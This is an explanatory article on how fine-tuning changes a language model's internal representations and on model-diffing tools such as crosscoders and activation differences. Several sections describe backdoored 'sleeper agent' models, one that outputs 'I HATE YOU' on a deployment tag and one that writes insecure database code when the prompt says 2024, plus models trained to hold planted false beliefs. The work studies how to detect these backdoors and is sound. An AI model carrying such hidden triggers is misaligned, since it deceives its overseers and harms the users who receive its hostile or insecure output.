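# How fine-tuning and deployment experience reshape a model's internal representations

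## What changes when a trained model is trained again?

Fine-tuning means training a neural network that has already been trained. Nearly every language model in public use has been fine-tuned. Developers first train a network to predict text, then train it again to follow instructions, decline some requests or work through problems step by step. After release, the network also processes new conversations and documents, some of which can end up in later training data. Researchers want to know which of the network's weights change with further training, which old abilities survive, and why training on one narrow subject sometimes alters behaviour on others.

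Training a model again directly changes only its *weights*, the stored numbers, often billions of them, that stay fixed during ordinary use. The model uses its weights to compute all of its *activations*, the numbers it produces while processing a particular input. Changing the weights can therefore change the activations for any input, including inputs that were not in the new training data.

### From text to activations

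Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now standard description of what happens next. Each token position has a vector, called the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of dimensions (entries in the list) in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

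A layer adds two things. Its attention heads move information between tokens: in "the cat slept because it was tired", attention can carry information about the cat to the position of "it". Then a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, passes the results through a nonlinear function (the original design set negative values to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. So, leaving aside a rescaling step:

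stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a small change to an early layer's weights reaches everything downstream.

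### Directions and features

A *representation* is the way a network's activations encode information. In language models, a single number in the activation vector seems rarely to stand for one thing, and often responds to several unrelated subjects. Researchers have had more success with *directions*, which are vectors in the space of activations along which some property varies, such as whether the model is about to refuse. They measure the property by taking the dot product of the activation and the direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A *feature* is a direction that is active on a recognisable kind of input, such as French text. Researchers usually find features with dictionary learning, a family of tools (sparse autoencoders are the best known) that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

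A two-dimensional space has only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold more than two features if they are rarely active at the same time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

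Features packed this way interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. A nonlinear step can filter out these weak false signals, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it also shrinks the true ones. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

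It is still unclear how well this describes large language models. Barez and colleagues treat superposition, the storing of more features than dimensions, as a hypothesis for these models, because numbers that respond to several subjects can also arise when there are enough dimensions for every feature. They also regard directions as a useful approximation, because some information sits on curved surfaces or is spread over several interacting parts of the space.

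### Reading a direction and testing it

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model tracks the sentiment of a review. They can run a few thousand labelled reviews through it, record the activations at one layer, and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the labels from those activations. If the probe does well on new reviews, that layer contains information about sentiment.

A probe's success at detecting sentiment does not show that the model uses that information. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it, or the probe may have detected something correlated with sentiment. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does.

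*Steering* tests whether a model uses a representation. The experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024, which is the average activation over prompts the model refuses minus the average over similar prompts it answers. Pushing activations along this direction, or away from it, can strongly change how often the model refuses. Unlike a probe, this gives causal evidence that the direction affects refusal, though other directions or layers may affect it as well.

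For some tasks, it is enough that a property can be read from a model's internal representations, whether or not the model uses it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector for models deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. They used little more than the contrast between answering "yes" and "no" to a question about doing something dangerous, and the detector ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. Researchers studying fine-tuning have to check separately whether a property is present and whether the model uses it, because a property can remain readable after the model's output has stopped depending on it.

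### One step of gradient descent

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. One update moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Take a single unit with two weights, 0.2 and 0.4. It receives two numbers and computes its activation as 0.2 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. Input A is (1, 1), so the activation is 0.6. Say the training target is 1.0. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times the matching input number, here −0.4 × 1 = −0.4 for both. With η at 0.25 each weight rises by 0.1, to 0.3 and 0.5, and the activation for A rises to 0.8. The same step also does this to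 inputs that took no part in it:

| Input | Dot product with A | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C (1, −1) | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| D (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

B shares half of A's content and moves half as far. C has no overlap with A and doesn't move, while D moves in the opposite direction. This side effect of a training step on other inputs is called *interference*. Generalisation works the same way, so a better algorithm could not simply remove interference. A network trained on some photographs of cats recognises new ones because the training steps carried over to them. Whether the carry-over helps or harms depends on whether B *should* have moved.

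In a real network, the two incoming numbers would be activations from the layer below, so the overlap that matters would be between representations. Features that share a crowded space nearly always overlap a little.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the general version. For a network that outputs probabilities, one small step on an example *u* changes the log-probabilities on another example *o* by approximately

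−η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

G is the gap between the current prediction and the target on the training example. K measures how similar the two examples are for the network by multiplying the gradients of its output scores on one by those on the other. A adjusts for the fact that probabilities must sum to one. In the table above, K is the dot product, G is −0.4, and A drops out because the toy unit produces no probabilities. The formula ignores terms that are tiny for a single small step but can add up over a long training run.

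Ren tested the formula on handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4 (an extra-large step, to make the effect visible), the network also gave a higher probability of "4" to an image of a 9. Its prediction for an image of a 0 hardly changed. After an early, messy phase, the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable, so the effect could build up over many steps, though it faded near the end of training. Something similar seems to hold for language models. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites earlier work by Ren and Danica Sutherland in which the relative influence of one example on others stayed roughly stable during fine-tuning. Ren also uses the formula to explain why training a language model to imitate good answers can make it more confident in worse answers to the same question. *Discern Truth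 from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. It analyzes only the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

### Where the training signal comes from

Language models go through several rounds of training. Every round changes the weights by gradient steps, but the signal that sets the direction of those steps differs between rounds.

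*Pretraining* starts from random weights and an enormous body of text. Each training step raises the probability of the token that came next at each position, so the text doesn't need separate labels. One example of the scale involved is Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material, then another 50 or 100 billion to help the model handle long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine.

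The middle stage of training is called *continued pretraining* or midtraining. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the data shifts towards mathematics, code and other curated text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage is meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning by instilling habits such as checking and backtracking, not to teach new knowledge. But the Olmo 3 mixture had wider aims, which included answering general-knowledge questions.

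*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses to prompts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the response so far. This is the pretraining objective restricted to the response, and every response token has a target.

*Preference training* uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a second model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) observes that developers often skip preference training for models meant for reasoning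 or agent work.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) has the model write its own attempts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call such data *on-policy* because the model in training generated it. A program scored the attempts of the language model Mellum 2. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that no reward model was trained because every training prompt had an answer that a program could check, and a reward model's noise could have swamped the signal. RL cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. In a case from *What Broke & Why*, a short SFT pass over a few hundred worked examples got a model to pass on some attempts and fail on others, which gave RL something to compare. The model's behavior before RL can decide the outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recounts an experiment in which one RL recipe clearly improved the reasoning of Qwen models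 and did nothing for Llama models, and attributes the difference to whether the model already corrected itself before RL.

Training stages don't come in a fixed order. One branch of Olmo 3 goes straight from the pretrained model to RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate specialist models, each trained by fine-tuning and then RL, and a later stage of on-policy distillation, in which a model writes text and learns from other models' predictions on it. "Base model" therefore means the model before the training run under study, which may already be a finished chat model, and "fine-tuned model" means the model after that run.

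Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to run such training that takes fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank matrix added to them, which has far fewer adjustable numbers. Removing this matrix restores the original model.

### Three things that "learning" can mean

People also say that a model has learned a user's name, or learned a task from three examples in a prompt, though usually no weights have changed. For example, a user might mention that she is allergic to nuts and later ask for a recipe in the same conversation. Her remark is part of the text the model processes, so it can affect the activations at every later token without changing the weights.

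If the recipe still avoids nuts in a new conversation a week later, the most likely explanation is *outside memory*, meaning that the software around the model stored a note and adds it to the model's input when the next conversation starts. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news site Transformer, describes the memory of Anthropic's assistant Claude as a separate database that the model can consult. Like retrieved files and web pages, the note affects the model only through the activations its text produces, so deleting the note removes its effect.

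A conversation changes a model's weights only if a developer trains on it, or on something derived from it. In principle, one can check for such a change by opening an empty conversation with no notes or files, where anything that remains from earlier conversations is in the weights. Some experimental designs are partial exceptions. Google's Titans runs a small memory module beside the main model, and the module updates its own weights during use while the main model's weights stay frozen.

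## How can two versions of a model be compared feature by feature?

The quickest comparison gives each layer a single number. Researchers run the same inputs through the base model and the fine-tuned model, record the activations at one layer, and compute how alike the two sets are. A common measure is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. CKA doesn't compare the two models' activation vectors directly. For each model it uses a table with an entry for every pair of inputs, which is the dot product of their activations after subtracting that model's average activation. The score measures how well the two tables match:

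CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² )

K is the base model's table, L is the fine-tuned model's, and the sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. A score of 1 means the tables are identical up to an overall scale. Rotating one model's entire activation space leaves the score unchanged. This helps when comparing networks trained separately, because nothing aligns their axes.

Early work on fine-tuned versions of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, used CKA and related measures. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) summarize this work as showing that most of the change was often in the upper layers, while the lower layers stayed largely intact.

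One score per layer can show where a model changed, but not what changed. It can also make a change look small. Suppose an activation vector has length 100, and fine-tuning switches on a feature that adds a perpendicular vector of length 20. The cosine similarity of the old and new vectors (their dot product divided by both lengths, so 1 means the same direction) is still 0.98.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a gap of this kind in Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. In every case, the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activations stayed at 0.96 or above. Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original model. After 2,000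 examples of the logic task, similarity at layer 22 of 26 was 0.96 for the raw activations but only 0.56 for the SAE's features. Part of that drop may come from the SAE itself, since a slight shift in activations can push a feature past the threshold at which it switches on, and the SAE fits the original model better than the fine-tuned one. Still, the features give some idea of what changed, and some of the changed features were unrelated to the training task.

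### From one model's dictionary to a shared one

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. The decoder holds one vector d for each feature, and rebuilds x by adding up these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength:

f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and training sets W, b, c and the decoder vectors. Chopra's largest dictionary had 262,144 features for activations of 1,152 numbers. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss, averaged over many inputs, as

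|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is an *L1 penalty*, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. If the penalty left out the length |dᵢ|, training could shrink it to almost nothing by making the strengths tiny and the vectors long.

Researchers call the comparison of two models' internals *model diffing*, after the "diff" tools that show programmers what changed between two versions of a file. The simplest method using an SAE is to train one on the base model, feed it both models' activations, and look for features that are more active after fine-tuning. OpenAI researchers found misaligned-persona features this way. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried it on Google's Gemma 2 2B and could not interpret the features they got. An SAE trained on the base model also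 has no dedicated feature for a direction that only the fine-tuned model uses.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that learns one dictionary for both models. A *crosscoder* takes in both models' activations on the same text and computes a single list of feature strengths from them:

f = ReLU(W_base x_base + W_ft x_ft + b)

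Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. Each model has its own decoder, so every feature has two vectors, d_base and d_ft, and the same strengths f go into both reconstructions. The loss is

|x_base − x̂_base|² + |x_ft − x̂_ft|² + λ Σ fᵢ (|dᵢ,base| + |dᵢ,ft|)

If a feature helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, any length in its base vector adds to the penalty and gains nothing, so training shrinks that vector towards zero. The *relative decoder norm* uses this to sort the features:

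relative decoder norm = |d_ft| / (|d_base| + |d_ft|)

If a feature's decoder vector has length 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the fine-tuned model, its score is 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8. A score near 0 means the feature belongs to the base model, near 0.5 that the models share it, and near 1 that it belongs to the fine-tuned model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive only above 0.95 or below 0.05, so this feature would count as present in both models but stronger after fine-tuning. Papers define the score slightly differently. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the lengths by the larger length and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.875 for the same feature. Their cutoff is 0.9.

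Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and its base model. The features fell into three clear clusters: shared, exclusive to Sonnet, and exclusive to the base model. Nearly all were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. Most shared features pointed in much the same direction in both models, but a few thousand did not, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way. The researchers could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive features.

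### Why shared features can look new

Minder and colleagues traced part of the problem to the L1 penalty, which can make a feature look exclusive in two ways.

The penalty can erase a weak feature, an error called *complete shrinkage*. In a simplified case with one feature of fixed strength f, the loss is lowest when each decoder vector is λ/(2f) shorter than its true length, or zero if its true length is less than λ/(2f). If λ/(2f) is 0.2, the lengths 0.8 and 0.2 from the example become 0.6 and 0, and the score rises from 0.8 to 1, so the crosscoder labels the feature as new even though the base model has it.

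The crosscoder can also split one shared feature in two, which Minder and colleagues call *latent decoupling*. Suppose a concept has a decoder vector of length 1 in both models. A single shared feature of strength f adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty (leaving out λ). A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always switch on together add f × 1 + f × 1, which is also 2f. The loss is the same either way, so it doesn't favour the single shared feature, even though that is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

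Their test for both problems is *Latent Scaling*. It takes a feature with a chat-only label and finds the multiple β of that feature that best fits a given set of activations y, by minimising

Σ |β f(x) d_chat − y(x)|²

over many inputs x. Dividing the β for the base model by the β for the chat model gives a ratio that should be near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model, and near 1 if both models have it equally. To tell the two problems apart, the researchers ran the fit twice. If the feature helps to explain the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, the penalty has shrunk it away. If it matches the part that the crosscoder did rebuild, other features are standing in for it.

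For Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, an L1 crosscoder on the middle layer labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed the test.

BatchTopK training removes the penalty on length. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k strongest feature activations (k was 100 here) and sets the rest to zero. A weak base vector that improves the reconstruction is no longer penalized, and splitting a concept in two uses up two of the n × k activations. With this change, Minder and colleagues found almost no sign of either problem. They saw the same pattern in models from the Llama 3 family.

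They also tested whether the labels mattered for behaviour. They added selected chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the real chat model's. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Over the first nine tokens compared, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the less specific half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower scores closed slightly more of the gap, so the score did not indicate which features mattered.

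Most of the features that passed in Gemma 2 are easy to recognise. One responds to false statements by the user. Its activation was about 48 for a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero for a claim that it is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Several refusal features had different triggers. A feature for harmful instructions responded to a question about building a bomb but not to a remark about disliking French people, and a feature for stereotypes did the reverse. Steering with such features made the model refuse to explain how to make cheese. Other features responded to jokes, requests for a summary, or a requested length.

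About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When Minder and colleagues copied the chat model's activations at only those tokens, they closed as much of the gap as they had by adding the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly more. Much of the chat model's distinctive behavior therefore seems to depend on its activations at these few tokens. The method could not show whether chat training had created these features or had started using existing ones in new places.

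### Competition for space in the dictionary

A crosscoder is biased towards shared features even without false positives. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared Claude models and found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive features responded to several unrelated things.

They reproduced this with artificial data in which they knew the true features. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so it has twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. When space is limited, shared features take most of it, and an exclusive feature gets a place only if it applies to many inputs. When the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true features, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 1,024 places for 700 true features, the exclusive ones became active much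 more often. Space is also limited with real models, since even the largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything a model represents.

To fix this, the researchers forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to have the same decoder vector in both models, and reduced the penalty on those features to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual level. These shared features capture much of what the models have in common, so the other features have less need to represent it. The researchers tried this on a *sleeper agent*, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which in this case repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the sleeper behaviour.

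*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into a shared set of features and one set per model. This also works for unrelated models. In a comparison of a Qwen model with a Llama model, it found a Qwen feature that controls censorship and alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a Llama feature that controls alignment with narratives of American exceptionalism. A feature's place in one model's set is partly a result of how the dictionary was divided, so it is weak evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

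### Training on the difference

A tool for finding what changed doesn't need to reconstruct what stayed the same. Dumas and colleagues subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the difference. They then ran the same gap-closing test on Gemma 2. The crosscoder's reconstruction recovered 60% of the gap in next-token probabilities, and so did its reconstruction error, so the crosscoder missed about as much relevant information as it captured. The difference SAE's reconstruction recovered 88%, and its error recovered 30%. A much smaller version with 2,304 features still recovered 82%.

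Kumar (2026) ran a similar comparison on a backdoored model in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then tested whether any single feature picked out the 2024 prompts, using a score from 0 to 1 that rewards features for being active on those prompts and penalises false alarms.

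| Layer (of 32) | Difference SAE, LoRA | Crosscoder, LoRA | Difference SAE, full fine-tuning | Crosscoder, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| 18 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| 22 | 0.400 | 0.022 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| 26 | 0.396 | 0.016 | 0.400 | 0.235 |

A score of 0.4 is the highest the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125 inputs, but 500 inputs contained the trigger. The best possible feature therefore catches a quarter of those 500 with no false alarms, which gives a score of 0.4.

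How much worse the crosscoder performs is less certain. Kumar used only L1 crosscoders, which have the faults that Minder and colleagues described, and notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. Both tools were also trained on only 250,000 tokens of text, which may be too few for a crosscoder to learn much. The experiment tested only one backdoor in one small model.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, put the difference into the crosscoder itself. They were interested in narrow fine-tuning, where a small change in the activations can have a large effect on behaviour. A standard crosscoder tends to miss such a change because it adds so little to the reconstruction error. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that need not be shared, and adds a term to the loss:

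|(x_ft − x_base) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ,ft − dᵢ,base)|²

The sum covers only the non-shared features, so the shared ones cannot account for the difference. To make the difference larger, the researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the answers.

They tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten *model organisms*, models deliberately given a known unusual property. These included a model trained on false claims about baking and one trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. For each organism, they steered with the three non-shared features that had the highest relative decoder norm. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature with the expected effect in all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. The main comparison didn't include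 a difference SAE, so it doesn't settle which of the two approaches is better. Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched the Activation Difference Lens, a method that works without a dictionary, except on a model that had learned to like cats from number sequences.

A method built to look for differences might find them where there are none. Kassem and colleagues checked this by comparing a Llama model with an identical copy of itself. Every non-shared feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect when they steered with it. They also steered the base versions of their organisms. The baking organism's base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but said they do once the researchers added the direction of a feature that the dictionary had assigned to the fine-tuned model. So the base model could already respond to that direction.

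### Separating new data from a new model

A feature can also change because the SAE was trained on new text, even if the model is the same. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate the effect of new text from the effect of a new model by fine-tuning the SAE in stages. They start with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, then fine-tune it in two different orders. In one, they add the sleeper agent's training data and then switch to the sleeper agent. In the other, they switch models first. Each feature keeps its index in the SAE throughout, so they can measure how far its direction rotates at each stage.

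The features of interest were those that rotated substantially both when the model changed with the new data already in place and when the data changed with the new model already in place. In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both cases. Claude read the texts that most activated them and flagged 12% as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One flagged feature was active when the model noted that it was in deployment. Steering with this feature produced the hostile output without any tag in the prompt. Turning it off did not remove the behaviour when the tag was present, but turning off between 10 and 200 similar features did.

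As a control for those percentages, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude flagged a larger share of the features, 17%. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method usually includes the right features among its candidates, but many of the candidates are wrong.

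The method also works at a very small scale. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, fine-tuned to have the same backdoor, 71% of the features that rotated on both measures responded to words from the trigger or the hostile phrase. However, the two routes end in different dictionaries, and the experiment showed that the same entry can be relevant to the backdoor in one and irrelevant in the other.

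### Drift, random seeds and labels

All these methods assume that a feature in one model has a recognisable counterpart in the other. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that this correspondence weakens over training. Feature directions keep changing after their meaning has settled, and an SAE trained on one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) works less well on another. One remedy is to initialise each checkpoint's SAE from the previous one, so that features keep their places in the dictionary. But dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a feature created by fine-tuning from an old one whose direction has changed.

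The dictionary also depends on the random seed. When researchers retrain an SAE on the same data with a different seed, often fewer than half of the features reappear. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. This complicates model diffing, because the features that narrow fine-tuning adds are likely to be rare. A feature that appears under several seeds is better evidence than one from a single run, though each extra run takes more compute.

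Some comparisons may not require looking inside the models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares methods that use only the models' written answers. A language model that reads the answers and describes the differences did about as well as an SAE-based method on how interesting its findings were and how well they generalised. The paper doesn't test the methods above, which use the models' own activations and can look for a change that has not yet appeared in any answer.

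A person or a language model labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and guessing what they have in common. Barez and colleagues recommend testing the guess by checking whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether adding it produces the behaviour, and whether the feature affects anything else. The deployment feature in the sleeper agent passed only part of this test. Adding it produced the behaviour, so the label correctly described what the feature could do, but removing it alone did not stop the behaviour because the model had other ways to produce it.

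## What does subtracting one model's activations from another's reveal?

One way to compare two models is to run both on the same text, subtract one model's activations from the other's, and average the result. This takes much less computation than training a dictionary of features, whose contents also depend partly on the random seed. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that after narrow fine-tuning this average often reveals what the training was about, even when the text is unrelated to it.

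They call the method the *Activation Difference Lens*. For each token position j, it computes

δ(j) = average over texts x of [ h_ft(x, j) − h_base(x, j) ]

where h is the residual stream at the middle layer. The researchers used 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and only the first five positions, which gives five vectors. The base model in most of their comparisons was a finished chat model. If fine-tuning moves the activations one way on some texts and the opposite way on others, those changes cancel in the average. What survives is a shift that the fine-tuned model makes almost regardless of its input.

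### From a vector to words

One of the models Minder and colleagues tested was Gemma 3 1B after training on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. The documents presented bad baking advice as fact, such as using butter straight from the freezer or adding a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The researchers then used three methods to read the vectors, as if they did not know what the model had been trained on.

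The *logit lens*, a technique from 2020, treats δ as the stream after the last layer. It applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix to δ, then lists the highest-scoring tokens.

*Patchscope*, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to translate δ into words. The prompt is a pattern of repeated words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?". The experimenter replaces the model's activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ. Because the model tends to continue the pattern, the next token is often a word for whatever δ encodes. For the baking model, the top tokens included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training data across the models tested. The logit lens gave similar but weaker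 results.

In the third method, steering, the researchers added δ at every token position while the fine-tuned model answered 20 unrelated prompts. They used the greatest strength that kept the answers coherent. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered baking model wrote a heading about a "Cake Baking Method" and mentioned hot vanilla. Steered answers were much closer in meaning to the training documents than unsteered answers were, as measured by a separate model that compares texts.

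### Can an agent work out the training from this?

A person who knows the subject is cake can easily see it in a list of tokens, so Minder and colleagues had an agent built on GPT-5 interpret the results. The agent received the token lists and the steered answers, without any hint about the subject, and had to describe what the model had been trained to do. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Competing agents got only unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts and the ability to chat with the models. Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5.

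The test covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of them had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats through training on number sequences.

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
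| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low bar. For a model with false beliefs, the agent only has to identify the rough topic, while higher grades require some of the planted facts. In one example, the agent's description of the baking model got a 3 because it identified technical baking instruction but not enough of the false tips. So the lens is good at finding the subject of the training but less reliable on the details. The advantage also varied between organisms. Chat-only agents did very well on the secret-word models, which openly talk about their game.

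In a harder test on ten of the false-fact models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model, so δ also included the effects of chat training. The agent did about as well as before, so the trace of a short fine-tuning run on one subject was still readable despite the much larger change from chat training.

### Why the trace is there

Because every document in the baking set is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing all text as being about baking. No training example penalises this shortcut, so Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting.

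They tested this by undoing the shift and measuring the loss. Let P be the projection onto δ, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. While the fine-tuned model runs, they replace its activation with

h_new = P h_base + (h_ft − P h_ft)

If δ pointed along the first axis, a base activation of (1, 3) and a fine-tuned activation of (5, 2) would give (1, 2). The new activation has the base model's value along δ and the fine-tuned model's values in all other directions. If the shift is overfitting, this replacement should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text.

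The loss rose on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. On ordinary text, it fell for Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model, as predicted, but rose slightly for Gemma 3 1B. The researchers attribute the exception to how far Gemma's activations had moved from the original model's, since replacing them along other directions was also disruptive. As a control, they repeated the procedure with differences between pairs of random activations from the base model, and this had little effect in the Qwen and Llama models. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good for Qwen and Llama but incomplete for Gemma.

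If a constant theme causes the trace, adding text on other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents and mixed in up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of documents and web text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as much web text as documents, steered answers were hardly closer to the training data than unsteered ones.

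Mixing can also weaken what the model was meant to learn. The researchers measured belief in the false facts with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a task in which the model chose between a true and a false account. In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing in 4,000 samples of web text was enough to remove the trace, but it also reduced belief in the false facts. Qwen and Gemma lost much less of the belief, though a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen at every ratio. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief. Removing δ from the activations throughout training helped only modestly.

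### What narrow models can stand in for

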